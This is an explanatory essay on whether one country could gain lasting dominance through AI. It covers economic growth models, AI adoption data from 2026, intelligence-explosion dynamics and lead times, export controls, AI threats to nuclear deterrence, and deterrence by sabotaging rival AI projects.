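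Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, are less confident about supplies. They expect a country's AI capability to grow rapidly at first, then level off as chips, electricity, water or skilled workers run short. These resources take different amounts of time to expand, so a country with plenty of chips may have to wait for power stations. Foreign suppliers can delay the limit, but rivals can bring it forward by attacking supplies. Iran has already targeted data centres with drones. The model contains no numerical estimates, so it cannot show whether growth would level off before or after one country became dominant.

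Forethought deliberately leaves out military responses. That is a large omission, because a country that saw itself becoming economically irrelevant would have a strong reason to act early.

### Could a leader keep its technology to itself?

Forethought is least sure about the spread of technology. Other countries can copy discoveries that a country at the frontier has to make itself, which is one reason Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. AI has already spread this way, as when the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, one published graph of how performance rose with computing power made it much easier to build similar systems. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers of any model for sale, and take apart any robot they can buy.

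A government could try to stop such sales, but its own companies would want to make them. Suppose American companies had AGI. The AI could do an enormous amount of thinking, but most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. The companies would therefore compete to sell their AI abroad. It might, for example, show German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots there. Forethought expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States for this reason, even if America has a big lead in AI.

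The argument therefore depends on demanding conditions. The leading country or bloc must produce more than half of world output, accept some short-term losses, and make a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Forethought considers two groups that might make this effort: a small faction that has seized power, or the United States and its allies acting against authoritarian countries. The US and its allies could build on existing controls on chip exports. A China-led bloc could do the same if China led in AI.

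Members of such a bloc might hesitate because if 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought replies that a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and that a single country would not have this problem because its government could stop any part from breaking away.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter expected far less leakage because no human needs to know the secrets once AI does the research, and a human spy cannot get a job in a company staffed by AI. The commenter thought that even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This is a good argument that spying would be less of a problem, provided the AI systems keep the secrets. It doesn't rule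 out leakage through products the country sells abroad, and a small nation that sold nothing would struggle to get the materials it needed.

Forethought applies the same reasoning to a single company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI. Suppose the company acquires equipment worth $1 trillion and has nine months before a competitor catches up. If the equipment could reproduce itself every month, it would be worth $512 trillion by then, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. But Forethought estimates that soon after AGI the equipment would double once a year, which would leave the company with less than $2 trillion. In a later note, Forethought says faster doubling is more plausible if AI has first improved itself a great deal.

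An economic lead could also become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead would stay ahead even after others copied its technology. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of the resources in space.

### Why adoption may matter more than invention

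Britain, Forethought's example of a country that pulled ahead, later lost its lead. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied that change and two others in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a country's lead depends on how widely it adopts a general-purpose technology, one that is useful across the whole economy, like electricity. This differs from the common explanation that the leading power is the one that dominates the newest industries.

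Germany, for example, dominated synthetic dyes and much of the chemical industry around 1900, but the United States became the world's most productive economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through many American industries, which relied on large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because it led in memory chips and consumer electronics. But American businesses made wider use of computers, and Japan never caught up.

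In both cases the advantage built up over decades, as in the table's comparison of 5% with 3%. If AI follows this pattern, the first country to build AGI could have the best laboratories but not the strongest economy, like Germany in 1900. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), by Ding and Allan Dafoe, estimated that adopting AI effectively would take decades and many further innovations if AI followed the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies.

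In a podcast interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, Ding said that the book does not fully explain Britain's rise. It examines how technology made Britain more productive, assuming technology was the main cause. The theory is also based on only three industrial revolutions, and none of them involved a machine that could do research or teach people how to use it.

Some observers think China has drawn the same lesson as Ding. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, argues that Beijing favours cheap models that anyone can download because it expects wide use to matter more than having the most powerful system. There is little sign so far that such models are widely used in America. Carollo and colleagues cite a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6% of AI users used open models, many of which are Chinese, although open models' share is growing quickly on platforms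 for heavy users. Exporting cheap AI may bring China influence abroad, but it could also hold down China's share of world output by helping other economies grow, which raises *h* in the formula.

### Do institutions set the pace?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world, but through people and organisations. They later stressed in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the word does not mean the effects will be mundane or predictable.

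"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes a technology's invention from its use, and predicts that use will lag by decades where mistakes are dangerous. One of its examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate when its developer tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Hospitals have good reason to adopt such tools slowly, and even a more capable model would still need to be tested in practice.

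In November 2026, after a year of rapid progress in AI, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated their view that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But even if AI found promising drugs much faster, for example, clinical trials would still take years. They treat this as a problem to work on, and ask whether simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could change their procedures.

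The main reply is that AI could speed up its own adoption. Factory owners had to work out for themselves how to redesign their factories around electric motors, but an AI agent could rewrite a company's old software, train its staff and prepare the paperwork for regulators. Companies founded around AI would have no old practices to change. Kapoor and colleagues note that many heads of AI companies go further and expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles.

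The reply is persuasive for office work, where much of the delay comes from tasks that AI can do. It is weaker where the delay has another cause. A trial that follows patients for three years will take that long even with AI, and a company that is liable for an AI's mistakes may want a person to check the AI's work, however good it is.

Faster adoption would not necessarily favour the leader, either. AI that helps a factory in Ohio reorganise could do the same for one in Germany or India. If AI makes itself easier to adopt everywhere, *h* rises along with *g*, and the world gets richer without one country pulling ahead. Anyone who expects both rapid adoption and a single dominant economy also has to explain what would keep other countries from using the technology.

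### Growth and adoption in 2026

The best data series on AI use by American businesses comes from a US Census Bureau survey that asks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. The figure then jumped to about 18% when the Bureau began asking about use in any part of the business, rather than only in producing goods and services. By December 2026 it was 25.0%, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This was 2.3 percentage points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier, which gives some support to the idea that adoption can exceed expectations.

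Large companies are ahead in adopting AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts the same survey and finds that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI in October. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives a higher figure, with more than half of businesses paying for an AI product or service. In Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues' *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 69% of firms use AI. Such percentages can mislead, since the executives in this last survey themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

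Investment is growing much faster than use. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that American data centres and their power supplies will require $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than the country spent on railways, electrification or highways during their booms. The limits that Clancy and Naugle describe are already visible. A single 200-megawatt campus uses as much electricity as 170,000 American households, and Van Nieuwerburgh argues that access to power and suitable sites matters as much to the expansion as better models and chips.

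So far, the AI boom has added little to American output. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman runs the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the extra spending on data centres since mid-2024. He finds that the spending had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6% together with the accompanying rise in share prices. The effect is small mainly because Furman assumes that three-quarters of the extra investment goes on imports, including about 90% of the spending on computers. If nothing changed elsewhere, a gain of 0.6% would lift a 26% share of world output to about 26.1%. The imports also send much of the money to producers in other countries, whose economies grow as a result.

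Furman's estimate covers only spending and excludes gains from using AI. Furman also cautions in *What If?* that this model tends to produce small responses and can understate effects. But the other evidence on productivity also suggests a small effect. Furman calls the signs of a gain "debatable and not large", and Carollo and colleagues attribute most of the recent rise in American productivity growth to causes that predate generative AI. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on productivity or employment at their own firms over three years.

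These results support Narayanan and Kapoor on one point, that great ability does not automatically produce growth. AI solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 but still barely showed up in national output. The results do not refute Forethought's argument, which starts from AGI and robots that can do most physical work. The delay between ability and growth could also be short. The strongest systems are only months old, and Carollo and colleagues expect large and lasting effects on productivity eventually.

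The executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8% over the following three years. If only one country made that gain every three years, starting with 26% of world output, it would take about 390 years to reach half. The executives were probably thinking of office software rather than factories that build themselves, so their forecast is a poor guide to a world with AGI.

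## How long could one country stay ahead in AI?

A country would need years to outgrow the rest of the world, but the top AI developers are usually only months apart. Many scenarios therefore depend on whether the leader could do something in a few months that its rivals could never reverse.

### Why months might be enough

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because months could separate AI at roughly human level from AI far beyond it. Amadori and colleagues quote this passage and found similar ideas inside the industry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage. Anthropic predicted in a pitch to investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

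Suppose country A develops AI that speeds up its research tenfold, and country B is six months behind. By the time B has the same AI, A has done six months of research at ten times the old pace, or five years of ordinary progress. That is a long time in this field, given that ChatGPT did not exist five years before December 2026.

If B cannot use its AI to speed up research, perhaps because it has too few chips, it will need five years to reach A's current level, and A will keep pulling ahead. If B's research also speeds up tenfold, B will reach that level in six months. A will then stay six months ahead, a lead that would take five years to close at the old pace of research. A will have each new invention to itself for half a year, but its factories and armed forces may need longer than that to put it to use.

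The policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh notes that the strong version of the argument also assumes that, beyond some point, the leader can hold or widen its advantage indefinitely. Faster research does not guarantee this, since rivals' research may speed up too.

### How AI could speed up its own development

The tenfold figure above was an assumption. A simple model of an intelligence explosion shows what might produce it. In this model, software quality is how much research a fixed number of chips can do, and *r* is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

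To double quality, total research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But if AI does all the research, each doubling also lets the same chips do twice as much research a month. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1).

Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1, because each doubling takes less time than the last, and slows when *r* is below 1. The table compares the leader after ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, with a follower six months behind on the same path. It assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

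| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Leader's software compared with the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months | About 110 times as good |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 38 months | 6 times as good |
| 1 | 1 | 60 months | Twice as good |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 148 months | 15% better |

The leader is six months ahead in every row, but how much that lead matters depends greatly on *r*. A follower that makes no special effort to catch up ends up almost level with the leader when *r* is 0.8, but too far behind to catch up when *r* is 2.

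If *r* is only slightly above 1, progress accelerates slowly, so the leader gains less than one might expect. At an *r* of 1.2, it takes about twenty doublings, or some four years, for software to start doubling ten times as fast as it did at first. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore depends on either a much higher *r* or a large one-off jump when AI first takes over from human researchers. Such a jump is conceivable because a company with a few thousand human researchers might be able to run hundreds of thousands of AI researchers, as in AI 2027.

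### What could stop an intelligence explosion?

With an *r* of 1.2, the model gives software of infinite quality after about four and a half years. Nobody expects that, but people who use such models think the models could hold for long enough to matter. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that they leave out an important factor, the time it takes to go round the loop once, which he calls the generation time. AI has to design a better system, and then someone has to train that system before it can start work on the next.

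Ord proves that AI's capabilities cannot grow to infinity in a finite time unless the length of each round of improvement shrinks towards zero fast enough. However large the gain from each round, a fixed number of rounds a year produces only a finite improvement. AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but improving the main stage of training takes months, and designing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines takes decades. Short loops such as rewriting software tools cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

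Ord considers it plausible that in an intelligence explosion, research would accelerate as AI replaced human researchers, settle at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off. Progress might level off well short of perfect intelligence, for instance because of the limits of silicon chips or a lack of training data for skills that are hard to put into words. If the leading country hits a ceiling that everyone faces, a country six months behind will catch up six months later.

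Short leads could still matter under Ord's analysis. A constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, even without an explosion in the mathematical sense. Ord warns that faster research would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and make a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical. Rendall and colleagues rank his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) among the strongest critiques of the idea. Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find as a field matures, that the slowest step in a process holds up the rest, and that chips and energy are physically limited. He also argues that huge gains in computing power have often produced much smaller gains in what computers can do.

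The model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, since this lowers *r*. That is a good reason to think *r* might be below 1, but only measurement could show that it is. The point about small gains depends partly on the choice of scale. Ord notes that chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo ratings, but Elo is a logarithmic scale of playing strength. The same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. This only partly answers Thorstad, because it does not establish which scale matters for power over a rival.

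The hardest objection to answer is that bottlenecks would limit how much AI can speed up AI research. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and ten times as many researchers with the same chips would spend much of their time waiting. AI could reduce the wait by choosing better experiments, running smaller ones and catching errors before an expensive run. But research could become ten times as fast only if the steps that AI cannot speed up originally took no more than a tenth of the time. If they took half, even infinitely fast AI could only double the pace.

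### How much is AI speeding up research now?

Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most information on this question comes from AI companies. One exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

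Estimates of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models are considerably uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main measure, an index of benchmark scores, gave a factor of 1.9, but METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Other ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

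At twice the old pace, a six-month lead is worth one year of ordinary progress, far less than the five years in the example. The lead would be worth more if the pace kept rising, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) The AI 2027 scenario's figures roughly support this, since its tripled pace of algorithmic progress in January 2027 would double overall progress.

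Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Ord gives a reason to distrust such extrapolations, which is that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because that depends on how returns behave much later. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether those times are getting shorter.

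AI progress has also sped up before for reasons other than self-improvement. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated since 2023 on three of its four measures, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those models improved two to three times as fast as other models. They first appeared during METR's baseline period, so they probably explain only part of the later speed-up, but a similar advance could look much like self-improvement.

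In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks without human help when the tasks would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI figures reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

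These rates measure how much work people can hand over, not how fast research advances. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of activity, and that people still chose the research priorities. An online commenter discussing an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa described a similar experience in product development. When code became easier to produce, the commenter's team tested more ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

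AI agents have done worse in tests of original research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This was an early test based on a single technique, and agents might do better on others, but the result suggests that AI will not immediately take over all of research.

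In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. AI was automating some parts of the research, but humans remained involved. Google and Anthropic may use AI differently or measure different things. If Anthropic's research had sped up and Google's had not, Anthropic should have been pulling ahead, but its public models were not doing so in the autumn of 2026.

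### Followers, thieves and free downloads

Google is a good example of a fast follower. Before it introduced Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026, it had gone more than seven months without a new top-tier model. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model scored 53 on the firm's intelligence index, up from 30 for Google's previous model, and matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On a separate index from Epoch AI, it tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, just behind two other models. So the prediction in Anthropic's pitch to investors had not come true by then. But Google's success left America's national lead unchanged, and because Google is very rich and has its own chips, it does not prove that a country short of chips could do the same.

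The best evidence for comparing countries comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest of these are Chinese. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best open-weight model scores about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models did six to seven months earlier, which is close to the six months in the worked example. The gap could be different in other fields. It may also be wider than this figure, which leaves out the leading American laboratories' unreleased models, because those are stronger than the ones they sell.

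Open-weight releases also limit how far behind other countries can fall. A country with no AI laboratory can download models about half a year behind the frontier, as long as Chinese companies keep releasing them. If they stopped, many countries would fall further behind the leaders, even if China did not.

Published methods help followers too. The technique that Owen and Bye's agents failed to match came from a public paper, so a rival company could read the paper and use the technique. As long as copying is much easier than discovering, a follower with mediocre AI researchers can make good progress. That advantage would shrink if AI made more of the discoveries and companies stopped publishing them.

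Theft could close a gap at once. In the example, if a spy from country B copied the weights of A's best model after six months, B would save five years of ordinary research. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts therefore expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

Stealing a model once is not enough for a country to keep up with the leader. If the leader's research is running at ten times its old pace, then two months after the theft the leader has made progress that would once have taken 20 months. The country that stole the model also needs chips to run it, and people or AI systems that understand how to improve it. In the AI 2027 scenario, China is two months behind again within six months of its theft.

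### Chips, export controls and secrecy

Chips are harder to copy than software, so they are America's most durable advantage. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work. Comparing two data centers doesn't show how much computing capacity each country has in total, but it does suggest that China would struggle to match the largest American training runs at a single location.

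If AI does the research, a country with fewer chips can run fewer researchers. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some AI researchers already use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. Suppose countries A and B have identical AI, but A has seven times as many chips, which is the ratio between American companies and China in the scenario *AI 2027*. If research output rises in proportion to chips, B needs three and a half years to do what A does in six months.

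That probably overstates A's advantage, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. Economists call this the "stepping-on-toes" effect, and Ord lists it as a standard feature of growth models. If output grew only with the square root of the number of chips, for example, B would need about 16 months instead. B could save more time by copying A's published results.

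Export controls are meant to preserve this advantage by keeping the best chips, and the machines that make them, from a rival. Amodei's remark about turning a temporary lead into a durable one comes from an essay that argues for such controls. The controls would be most effective if an intelligence explosion came soon, because a country can copy a training method in months but needs many years to build an advanced chip industry. If transformative AI is still 15 years away, China may have good chips of its own by then, and the controls would have given it a strong reason to develop them.

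Secrecy can also lengthen a lead. Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could accelerate other developers. This may have slowed rivals, but it also prevents outsiders from checking METR's central conclusion. Even the developer may not be sure how far it has got. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. A foreign government would know even less and might overestimate the lead.

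The leader might also choose to give up some of its lead. In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. A country that stopped for six months on its own would lose a six-month lead. It would lose less if its rivals were not trying hard to catch up, and Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

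## Could AI overturn the military balance, and how would rivals respond?

A country that led in AI by a few months would gain most if it could use that time to build what RAND calls a wonder weapon. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a wonder weapon that decided a war between them would have to eliminate what strategists call the victim's secure second strike, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack.

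### The proposed wonder weapons

In one proposed cyberattack, AI agents would find flaws in an enemy's software, break into thousands of systems and wait. At a chosen moment, they would shut down power stations, radars and the links that carry orders to nuclear forces.

No publicly known cyberattack has come close to this. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) writes that attackers have had too few experts, worked under complex secrecy rules and struggled to predict what their operations would do. He expects AI agents to help mainly with the shortage of experts.

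That shortage is already easing. In tests reported in RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, the coding agent Claude Code carried out complex attacks from simple instructions that showed no real knowledge of hacking. Some of the tasks had been too hard for fairly skilled people using the chatbots of 2025. However, the tests included no defenders, and RAND notes that AI may be helping defenders too. Anyone attacking nuclear forces would also need to be confident beforehand that the attack would work, and having more hackers does not automatically provide that confidence.

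AI might also find hidden weapons. Missile submarines and truck-mounted launchers survive because an enemy does not know where they are. AI could compare sonar, satellite and radio data much faster than human analysts, and might recognise a submarine from traces that mean little on their own.

The third idea is a missile defence that stops nearly every warhead, as President Reagan hoped his "Star Wars" programme would. Even an imperfect defence could be dangerous when combined with a surprise attack, since it would only have to stop the missiles that survived the attack.

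### Why a nuclear deterrent is hard to defeat

Suppose a country has 200 launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average, ten launchers survive. If the attempts are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors out of 200 | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 1 in 28,500 |
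| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.95% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker who fails only once in 2,000 attempts still has a one-in-ten chance of facing retaliation, and a single surviving submarine could destroy several cities.

Missile defence would improve the attacker's odds. Suppose each launcher carries one warhead, the attacker destroys 95% of the launchers, and its defences stop 90% of the warheads fired from the rest. Each launcher then has a 0.5% chance of getting a warhead through, and the attacker has a 37% chance of not being hit. If each launcher carries four warheads, the attacker's chance of not being hit falls to 3%.

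Smaller arsenals are easier to destroy completely. If an attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each launcher, a country with only 20 launchers would lose all of them 36% of the time. At 99%, it would lose all of them 82% of the time. Better AI could therefore threaten small nuclear powers well before it threatened large ones.

All these figures assume that the attempts are independent, which they would not be if a single failure could disable many launchers at once. Suppose a cyberattack has a 95% chance of cutting all 200 launchers off from their commanders, and otherwise does nothing. On average ten launchers can still fire, as before, because there is a 5% chance that all 200 can. But the chance that none can fire rises from 1 in 28,500 to 95%.

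Separate ways of sending orders help against a weakness that all launchers share, while building more launchers does not. If an attacker has a 10% chance of cutting each of two links, and the links have no weakness in common, the chance of cutting both is 1%.

A shared flaw can also hurt the attacker. One mistake in its targeting software could make all 200 attempts miss, and the attacker might not discover the mistake until the war had begun.

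### Fearon's case that deterrence would survive

The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. He starts from Thomas Schelling's point that a country can use nuclear weapons against an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. In Fearon's view, even enormous economic growth from AI would not change that.

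Fearon compares great-power war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. With nuclear weapons, a conflict is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. A country with much better AI might therefore still back down over an issue that mattered more to its rival.

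AI would change this only if it made possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, many of them involving sensors, missiles and people, and nobody could test the whole plan in real conditions. Fearon does not see how even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. He also cites Edward Geist's argument that combining so much sensor data may be too hard for any computer, because information is missing and there are too many possibilities.

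The defender can make the task harder still with decoys. If the attacker has enough weapons to hit 200 targets, and the defender adds 200 convincing decoys to its 200 launchers, about half the weapons will be aimed at decoys. The attacker will therefore miss about 100 real launchers.

Fearon suggests a countermeasure to each of the wonder weapons:

- Against cyberattacks, a country can separate its nuclear systems from other networks more strictly, and combine encryption with random codes printed on paper.
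- If the oceans became transparent, missile submarines could move to large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy vessels could not follow them.
- Against missile defence, a country can use missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles altogether. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Small nuclear devices could also cross borders as drugs do.

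Some of these measures would be dangerous. A missile that no longer needs instructions after launch is safe from interference, but its owner cannot call it back. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore deterrence could be costly and risky. Rendall and colleagues worry that weaker nuclear powers might let AI decide when to launch. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions.

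Research on detecting submarines could advance much faster than navies can replace their fleets, as in the scenario by Pruet and colleagues. But the attacker would face delays too, because it must build and install sensors across an ocean before it can use its discoveries. Fearon's argument is therefore more convincing for a country that sees the threat coming and has a large arsenal than for one that has neither advantage. North Korea is a doubtful example because Fearon's reasoning requires it to have forces that would survive a first strike.

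A more basic objection is that people cannot know what a superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues suggest that humans speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This counts against confident predictions in either direction. Fearon replies that if AI might do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy could protect anyone. Racing to build such a system would not make sense either, because nobody could trust their own government with it.

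Fearon makes one exception to his conclusion. He does not know what a country could do if AI could control the minds of its leaders or the people who run its nuclear force. He thinks this is unlikely, and he calls the idea that AI could make huge majorities believe whatever its owner wanted "fanciful". So his case for nuclear deterrence relies partly on limits to AI's ability to persuade.

### Speed and cleverness against prepared defences

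Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and nuclear powers can still fight over lesser interests. AI might matter more in such wars. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that the first country to use AGI in war would gain real advantages, but that people tend to overestimate them.

Intelligence is of limited help against a deliberately unpredictable opponent. If a defender can guard only one of two roads and chooses by tossing a coin, even a perfect strategist will run into the defender half the time. A very clever plan can also remain a gamble, and AGI might identify the best gamble without making it safe. Germany defeated France in 1940 by deceiving the Allies about where its main attack would come, but if Allied generals had understood sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the German army.

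Well-prepared defenders spread out, hide and retreat when necessary, and modern weapons quickly destroy forces that gather in one place. AGI could help an attacker break through such defences with the fewest possible losses, but Weisiger argues that the losses would still be heavy. AI could also have blind spots, which an enemy would look for.

Speed might not make drone swarms decisive, even if they could react faster than any human defender. Weisiger points to Ukraine, where both sides have answered drones with jamming and simple nets. Drones and other machines also do not last long under heavy fire. An army that relied on them would need constant replacements, so its factory output would limit how much it gained from better AI.

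Fearon expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in many land battles, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better surveillance makes them easier to hit. At the start of a war, though, he thinks AI might help the attacker. China, for example, might use it to improve its missile targeting and disable American forces in the western Pacific while attacking Taiwan. A country that could remove all enemy intruders from its own networks while shutting down the enemy's might also have a large temporary advantage, though Fearon does not know whether this is realistic.

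One weakness of the argument from Ukraine is that both sides there innovate at broadly similar speeds. If one side could redesign its drones every week and the other every six months, the slower side would keep building defences against weapons that its enemy no longer used. The factory constraint that Weisiger raises limits this advantage but doesn't remove it, because new software can improve existing drones overnight.

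Weisiger's confidence in separating systems from the internet also needs qualifying, because Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reached a plant with no direct internet connection. But one success does not make such attacks reliable, and a country planning to disarm a nuclear power would need near certainty of success.

Even complete victory on the battlefield might not bring political control. The United States defeated the armies of Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the kind of government it wanted. Weisiger suspects AI could make occupation harder, because people would resist a message more strongly if they thought it might be AGI propaganda.

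### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that feared a rival's AI could attack the AI project before it produced any weapons. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a theory of deterrence on this idea and named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Under this theory, if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would secretly sabotage its training runs or, if necessary, damage its data centres. Because every government expects this, none should make the attempt. They think the threat is believable because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

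The theory works only if governments detect a dangerous project in time. Satellite images can show missile silos, but not whether a data centre is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. As Sarah Kreps notes, much of the important progress lies in code, data and private computing clusters. Spies could learn more, but a government might then have to trust a few human sources when deciding whether to attack a nuclear power.

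Setting a threshold for an attack is also hard, because AI research can speed up gradually, with no single event that clearly justifies attacking. Even METR could not be sure whether Anthropic had crossed its own early warning threshold. A foreign government that acted too soon would be attacking ordinary commercial research. If it waited too long, the rival's AI might be good enough to protect itself. The two governments might also have different thresholds in mind and discover this only after an attack.

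Escalation is also a concern. RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* says the basic threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues likewise find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, and say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough.

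Secret sabotage would carry less risk of war, but it would be a poor warning. Engineers might blame a failed training run on a software fault, and their government would then learn nothing about what its rival would tolerate. If the government did suspect sabotage, it might blame the wrong country. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that a country cannot easily deter attacks by threatening punishment if it cannot prove who carried them out.

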